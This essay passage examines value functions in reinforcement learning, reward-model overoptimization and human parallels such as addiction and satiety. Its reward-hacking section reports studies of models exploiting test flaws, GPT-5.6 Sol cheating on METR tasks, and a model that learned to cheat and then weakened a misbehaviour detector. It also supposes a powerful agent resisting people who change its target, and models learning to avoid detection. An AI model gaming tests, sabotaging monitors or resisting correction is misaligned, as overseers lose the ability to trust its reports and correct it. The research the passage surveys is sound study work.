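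GPT-5 may well have identified the correct steps. But the value of a partial solution depends on which model has to continue from it, and a strong model can easily overrate a promising start that a weak model will fail to finish. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how well GPT-5 would predict its own success. It might estimate its own abilities more accurately than another model's, or it might overestimate them.

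DeepSeek-R1's results give a rough measure of how much a model could gain by recognising its own correct answers. On the 2024 AIME, a single attempt succeeded 79.8 per cent of the time. With 64 attempts per problem, at least one was correct on 90 per cent of problems, so a perfect judge of finished answers could have added about ten points. Choosing the most common answer raised the score to 86.7 per cent. Agreement between attempts is therefore a useful sign of success, but it would fail on any problem where the model keeps making the same mistake, and it is available only after the attempts are finished.

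Models do show something like self-evaluation during an attempt. During training, R1-Zero began to write longer answers in which it checked earlier steps and tried alternatives, and its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased at one stage. Nobody had shown it how to do this. The outcome reward reinforced checking because attempts in which the model caught its mistakes more often ended in a correct answer. The checks are far from reliable, since DeepSeek reports that R1 still gets stuck in wrong lines of reasoning.

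GRPO also makes poor use of these checks. Suppose that a model spends a thousand tokens on a hopeless approach, notices, starts again and solves the problem. In the group of eight, the tokens spent on the hopeless approach get +1.73, the same as the rest of the response. A value function, as Sutskever describes it, could send a signal back to the choice made a thousand steps earlier as soon as the model concluded that the approach was unpromising. R1-Zero's checks help it finish the current problem, but they don't train it to avoid the bad choice next time.

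Developers also use models to produce rewards for tasks that no program can check. To make R1 more helpful, DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers. V3 wrote its own answer to each question, then judged the two candidates against it. It judged each pair four times, with the candidates in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek then trained a reward model on the remaining 66,000 pairs and used it to score R1's answers.

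This gave R1 a standard for questions that have no single right answer, but DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because it had found that longer use could lead R1 to exploit them. DeepSeek had more confidence in models that compare a short answer with a known correct one. It found model graders much less dependable for long pieces of writing, where correctness is partly a matter of opinion.

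### Will value functions return?

When Patel raised DeepSeek's doubts about predicting success from a partial solution, Sutskever replied that they sounded like "such lack of faith in deep learning". He fully expected developers to use value functions in future, if they weren't doing so already.

The best test of that expectation so far comes from Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, who compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They found that the answer depends heavily on the batch size, meaning the number of attempts that the learner collects before each update. A critic reduces the noise in an update, but its mistakes can turn the update in a slightly wrong direction. Collecting more attempts averages out the noise and leaves the critic's mistakes as they were. Wei and colleagues summarise this as

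accuracy of the update ≈ c ÷ √(1 + ν/B)

where B is the batch size, ν measures the noise, and c is the accuracy that the method would reach with unlimited attempts. An accuracy of 1 means that the update points in exactly the direction that would raise the reward fastest. Suppose that a method with a critic has a c of 0.8 and a ν of 100, and one without a critic has a c of 1 and a ν of 1,000:

| Attempts per update | With a critic | Without a critic |
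|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

With these invented numbers, the two methods tie at 1,500 attempts. The real experiments followed the same pattern. In mathematics, the best version of PPO led by about 2 to 3 percentage points with 4 or 16 attempts per update, but GRPO had matched or passed it by 1,024. In a second set of experiments, a model worked as an agent, typing commands into a computer for up to 64 turns to complete a task. PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 attempts, and the methods tied at 2,048.

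These results fit Sutskever's view that a value function only speeds up learning, and they show when the extra speed justifies the computing a value function needs. With 128 attempts per update, one version of PPO trained an agent that performed as well as the one GRPO trained with 512, and used 91 hours of graphics-card time instead of 342. But at the largest batch size, GRPO needed 18 to 29 per cent less computing than PPO to reach the same level.

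Longer tasks should favour critics, because a single result is then used to judge more actions. When Wei and colleagues lengthened a simulated running task from 5 actions to 200, the noise in GRPO's updates grew 28-fold, and the more careful versions of PPO were still ahead at the largest batch size tested, 65,536 attempts. Developers increasingly want models to work for hours on one task, and each attempt takes more computation as tasks get longer. Both trends make Sutskever's expectation more plausible than it looked when DeepSeek published its paper. It is unclear whether the leading companies have acted on it. Sutskever said only that R1 and OpenAI's o1 were "ostensibly" trained without value functions.

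A learner driver is at the far end of this scale, with one trip at a time and each trip taking time and carrying risk, so a critic should be even more useful to a learner driver than to a language model. But the critics in Wei and colleagues' experiments were given information that no learner driver has. In mathematics they were given the correct answer and a worked solution, and in the agent tasks they were given the tests that would grade the result. That is acceptable in training, because the policy is never given this material and the finished model doesn't need the critic. However, PPO's lead came from critics that had this information, and Wei and colleagues' main comparison does not show how much of the lead would remain without it.

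## Whether a judgement of success stays sound when it is pursued

A critic can be accurate about ordinary attempts and still fail once a learner acts on its forecasts, because the learner moves towards whatever scores well, and some options score well only by mistake. A judgement of success that stays sound when a learner pursues it is robust in the second sense, meaning that it is hard to corrupt. Sutskever told Patel that the human value function is robust, with a few exceptions around addiction.

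### Choosing the best score also chooses errors

Suppose an app scores each attempt a learner driver makes at a bend. Each score is the attempt's true quality plus a random error. Quality and error each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If she picks an attempt at random, its error is as likely to be negative as positive. But if she picks the highest-scoring of 100 attempts, its score will be about 3.5 and its true quality only about 1.8. High scores go to attempts that were good, lucky or both, so choosing by score also selects for luck.

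Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for errors of this kind. When both averages are zero, it is

expected quality = score × variance of quality ÷ (variance of quality + variance of error)

In the example the variances are equal, so on average half of any score is luck. The app's scores are exaggerated, but the driver still does better by comparing more attempts. Quality would fall only if the scores were badly wrong for some unusual kind of driving. Suppose one attempt in a thousand triggers a fault that awards 10 points for a bend whose true quality is −5.

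| Attempts compared | Best score, no fault | True quality, no fault | Average true quality, with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | −5.0 |

The fault hardly matters when there are ten attempts to choose from, but it usually determines the result when there are a thousand. The app is equally accurate in every row. A check on a few dozen ordinary drives would probably miss the fault.

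### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Because human judgements are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its preferences as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate it from examples, then optimized answers to score well on these smaller models.

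At first the answers improved by both measures. Then the true score began to fall while the imitation's score was still rising. When the researchers generated many answers and kept the best-scoring one, the true score followed

true quality = d(α − βd)

Here d, the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence, is how far the chosen answers have moved from what the original model would write. The number α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly the imitation's errors cancel it. True quality peaks when d is α ÷ 2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after comparing up to 1,000 answers at a time, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a slightly different formula.

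Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. People also sometimes prefer an answer that only looks right, a problem the experiment leaves out.

More training data for the reward model delays the fall, but at a steep price. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

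√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons that the reward model learned from and K is the distance moved, equal to d². Optimizing much further than log M gains nothing and risks doing harm. Read literally, the formula implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40 per cent. The researchers tested reward models across that range and the formula fitted well. For their smallest reward model, though, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the diminishing returns are better established than the exact curve.

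### Reward hacking in 2025 and 2026

Developers can avoid learned reward models by having a program check each answer, as DeepSeek did for mathematics and code. But the program can also have flaws that models exploit. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave language models tasks with tools and counted how often they exploited a flaw in the test. The rates ranged from 0 per cent for two Claude models to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason from outcome rewards. The rate was 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without that training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats this comparison as suggestive because it covers one family of models and one set of tasks, and warns against pooling rates from different tests.

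That warning seems right. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and found that a model's rate of cheating in one setting did not predict its rate in another, partly because some loopholes are easier to find. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that further reinforcement learning did not correct the failures it studied. It attributes them to capable models pursuing imperfect measures rather than to any particular training choice.

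Cheating can also make it hard to measure what a model can do. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses more than 100 coding tasks to measure a model's "50% time horizon". This is how long a task would take a human if the model completes tasks of that length half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids.

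| How METR treats cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The test scores could not distinguish a model that does long tasks well from one that finds ways around them, so the answer depended on how people judged individual attempts.

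A model can score well by cheating and still recognise that it has cheated. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR described asking OpenAI's o3 ten times whether this kind of cheating was what the user wanted, and it said no every time. What a model reports when asked may differ from what guided it during the task, but the result suggests that a model can evaluate itself soundly while still acting to raise its score. Better self-evaluation would help only if training gave the model a reason to act on it.

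Learning to cheat on one task may also make a model behave worse on others. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that it could cheat on. As it learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to its training. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims, and when asked to work on a tool for detecting this kind of misbehaviour, it tried to weaken the tool in 12 per cent of trials. Conventional safety training improved its behaviour in conversation, but much of the problem remained when it worked as an agent.

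Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting removed most of the wider effects, even though the model still cheated. Apparently it was learning something about what sort of agent it was, as well as how to pass tests. The experiment supports the conclusion of the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that reward hacking tends to generalize. But MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks that allowed it, so the experiment shows that reward hacking can generalize, but not how often it does.

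### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

Addiction is the nearest human equivalent, because a drug can act on the learning signal itself. The neuroscientist David Redish modelled this in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004). Normally a prediction error shrinks as the learner comes to expect the reward, as it did with the monkeys' juice. Cocaine and some other drugs raise dopamine by their chemical action, however well the user expects them. Redish therefore wrote the error as

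the larger of r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D and D

where D is the drug's direct effect on dopamine. The error can never fall below D, so each use raises the value of whatever led to the drug. Suppose that a treat has a reward of 1, that a drug has no reward except a D of 1, and that each error moves the value by half its size.

| Times taken | Value of the treat | Value of the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
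| 2 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 5.0 |

The value assigned to the treat settles at what the treat is worth, while the value assigned to the drug grows without limit. This would explain why some people go on choosing a drug over work and family even when they no longer enjoy it much.

The model also predicts that blocking will fail with cocaine. If the drug always seems better than expected, rats should learn about a second signal for it even when the first already predicts it. In 2007, Leigh Panlilio and colleagues found that blocking still occurred in rats trained with cocaine. That year, Magalie Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94 per cent preferred the saccharin. Most rats with long experience of cocaine did too, which is hard to reconcile with the drug's value growing to exceed that of every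 other reward.

People also recover more often than the model implies. Lee Robins studied American soldiers who had served in Vietnam, where about a fifth of enlisted men said they had been addicted to narcotics. Only about 5 per cent of those men became addicted again in the ten months after they came home. In 2008 Redish and two colleagues listed ten ways decision-making can go wrong in addiction, and overvaluing the drug was only one of them. His original idea still explains well how a drug could corrupt the signal that values are learned from, but the runaway growth it predicts looks wrong.

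Sutskever's "few exceptions" affect many people. In the US government's 2024 drug use survey, 48.4 million people, or 16.8 per cent of those aged 12 and over, met the criteria for an alcohol or drug use disorder in the past year, though many cases were mild. The World Health Organization estimates that 400 million people worldwide had an alcohol use disorder in 2019. Yet most people who try most drugs never become dependent. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues estimated in 2011 that about 21 per cent of American cocaine users become dependent at some point, compared with 23 per cent for alcohol, 9 per cent for cannabis and 68 per cent for nicotine.

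### Slot machines and plentiful food

Gambling can mislead people without any drug. In 2009 Luke Clark and colleagues had people play a simple slot machine that sometimes stopped one position short of a win. Players found these near-misses less pleasant than other losses, but when they had chosen the winning symbol themselves, near-misses made them more eager to keep playing. Near-misses also activated some of the brain regions that responded to wins.

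Nearly parking correctly is a good sign for a learner driver, because skill carries over to the next try. Each spin of a slot machine is independent, so a near-miss doesn't help predict the next result. A player's sense of getting closer would be sound in a game of skill, but skill makes no difference on a slot machine. The effect on behaviour may be small, however. Jeffrey Pisklak and colleagues reviewed half a century of research in 2020, ran further experiments, and found little support for the idea that near-misses keep people gambling for longer.

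The evidence about appetite is stronger. In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues kept 20 adults in a hospital research unit and gave them ultra-processed food for two weeks and minimally processed food for another two. Both diets offered the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat and fibre, and people could eat as much as they liked. They ate about 500 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained nearly a kilogram, but lost about as much on the other diet. According to the World Health Organization, 16 per cent of the world's adults were obese in 2022.

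Some of this is a failure to generalize to plentiful food, but food companies also try out recipes and keep the ones that people buy most, so they are optimizing against the customer's appetite. They are like the driver with 10,000 scored attempts, where the score is how much someone wants another mouthful. Casinos can select their machines in the same way. So people's judgement can come under strong pressure even when they make little effort to exploit it themselves.

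### Why people usually hold up

Sutskever called human beings "semi-RL agents". They pursue a reward, he told Patel, until their emotions make them tire of it and they pursue another. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin had already given this idea a mathematical form in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014). In their model the body has a target level, h*, for each of its needs, such as energy, water and warmth. Its drive, D, measures how far the present levels, h, are from those targets:

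D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

H stands for all the present levels together, the sum runs over the needs, and n and m set how sharply the drive grows with distance. Something that changes the levels by K then has the reward

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

so reward is whatever brings the body closer to balance. Suppose that energy is the only need, that n is 4 and m is 2, and that a hungry person is 10 units below target. The drive is then the square of the distance. Each meal supplies 4 units.

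| Meal | Distance from target before | Distance after | Reward | Reward if taste adds 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 below | 6 below | 64 | 84 |
| Second | 6 below | 2 below | 32 | 52 |
| Third | 2 below | 2 above | 0 | 20 |
| Fourth | 2 above | 6 above | −32 | −12 |

The same meal goes from very rewarding to unpleasant, so the person stops after two. They also can't gain by starving themselves to enjoy eating again. They lose exactly as much reward by getting hungrier as they gain by recovering, and discounting makes the gain worth less because it comes later. A reward for every meal eaten would not have this protection.

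The last column shows how the protection can fail. To account for overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a separate reward for taste that doesn't depend on need, and this reward makes the third meal worth having. In a later paper on cocaine, they and their colleagues proposed that long use slowly moves the target, so that the user needs more of the drug to feel normal. Satiety therefore depends on accurate readings of the body and a stable target.

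Competing drives limit the damage from any one of them. Someone absorbed in a game eventually wants sleep or company. In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues found that rats trained to take methamphetamine or heroin nearly always chose contact with another rat when they had to choose between that and the drug. Competing drives may also help explain why so few of the soldiers relapsed, since they had gone home to families and jobs and away from cheap heroin. Sutskever made a similar point about governments, which are designed to have parts that constantly oppose one another.

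Other people also correct mistaken judgements, and Gao and colleagues' work suggests how much this could be worth. If developers stop k times during training to collect fresh human judgements and build a new reward model, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts that the final true quality rises by

βd log k

The benefit is greatest when errors build up quickly (a large β) or optimization goes far (a large d). The calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. In the calculation, new reward models correct only the errors that grow with distance, so the exaggeration due to ordinary noise remains. People constantly get similar corrections from friends, employers and driving instructors.

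### More robust, or under less pressure?

The last possible safeguard is that people usually have little power to optimize their own rewards. They cannot try 10,000 versions of an evening and keep the one that felt best, and until recently they could hardly reach the brain's reward circuits except by doing things in the world. When scientists removed that limit, some of the other safeguards failed. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner let rats press a lever that sent a current into parts of their brains. Olds later recorded rats pressing it thousands of times an hour, with no sign of having had enough. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman who had an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain. She found the stimulation pleasurable, and at her worst she used it all day and neglected her family and hygiene.

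One patient is weak evidence about people in general, but the history of cocaine supports the same conclusion. Andean people have for thousands of years chewed coca leaves, which release cocaine slowly and in small amounts. Purified cocaine that people can inject or smoke is much more addictive, although it acts on the same brain.

Experiments with machines can vary how hard a reward is pursued while keeping the reward the same. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan and colleagues trained programs to control some of the cars in simulated traffic. They wanted shorter journeys but rewarded a higher average speed. Small networks improved both, but a larger network given the same reward learned to hold a car back on the slip road, which kept the motorway fast while the cars behind it waited.

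So people's judgements of success stay sound largely because the pressure on them is weak. Weak pressure isn't the whole explanation, because most people who use cocaine or visit a casino don't lose control, and many turn down an addictive drug that they expect to enjoy. The human reward system seems moderately hard to corrupt, with safeguards suited to an agent that is slow to find the system's faults. A fair comparison would put people and machines under equal pressure, but nobody has a common measure of that pressure. Gao and colleagues warn that their measure, d, can't be used even to compare two methods of optimizing the same language model.

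The human system's safeguards are sufficient only because people have limited power, so they would not be sufficient if engineers copied them into a more capable agent. Satiety would help in one way. An agent rewarded for keeping a warehouse's stock at a target level would stop ordering when it reached that level, whereas one rewarded for each delivery would keep ordering. But Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, maximizing the reward they define amounts to minimizing future departures from the target. A powerful agent could therefore keep acting long after the warehouse was full, guarding against anything that might disturb the stock, including people who wanted to change the target. Competing drives would restrain it only if it could not satisfy them all at once.

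Theory suggests that the danger grows with a system's power. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Henrik Marklund and colleagues, in which optimizing for outcomes probably ends in catastrophe when an agent has a very large number of them to choose from. Sutskever's suggestions to Patel address this danger. He suggested capping the power of the strongest systems, and wondered whether the answer might be not to build "an RL agent in the usual sense", though he did not say what to build instead.

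Correction by others is the safeguard developers now use most, but it works only while they can see what needs correcting. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it. METR says it could become more worried if later models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection.
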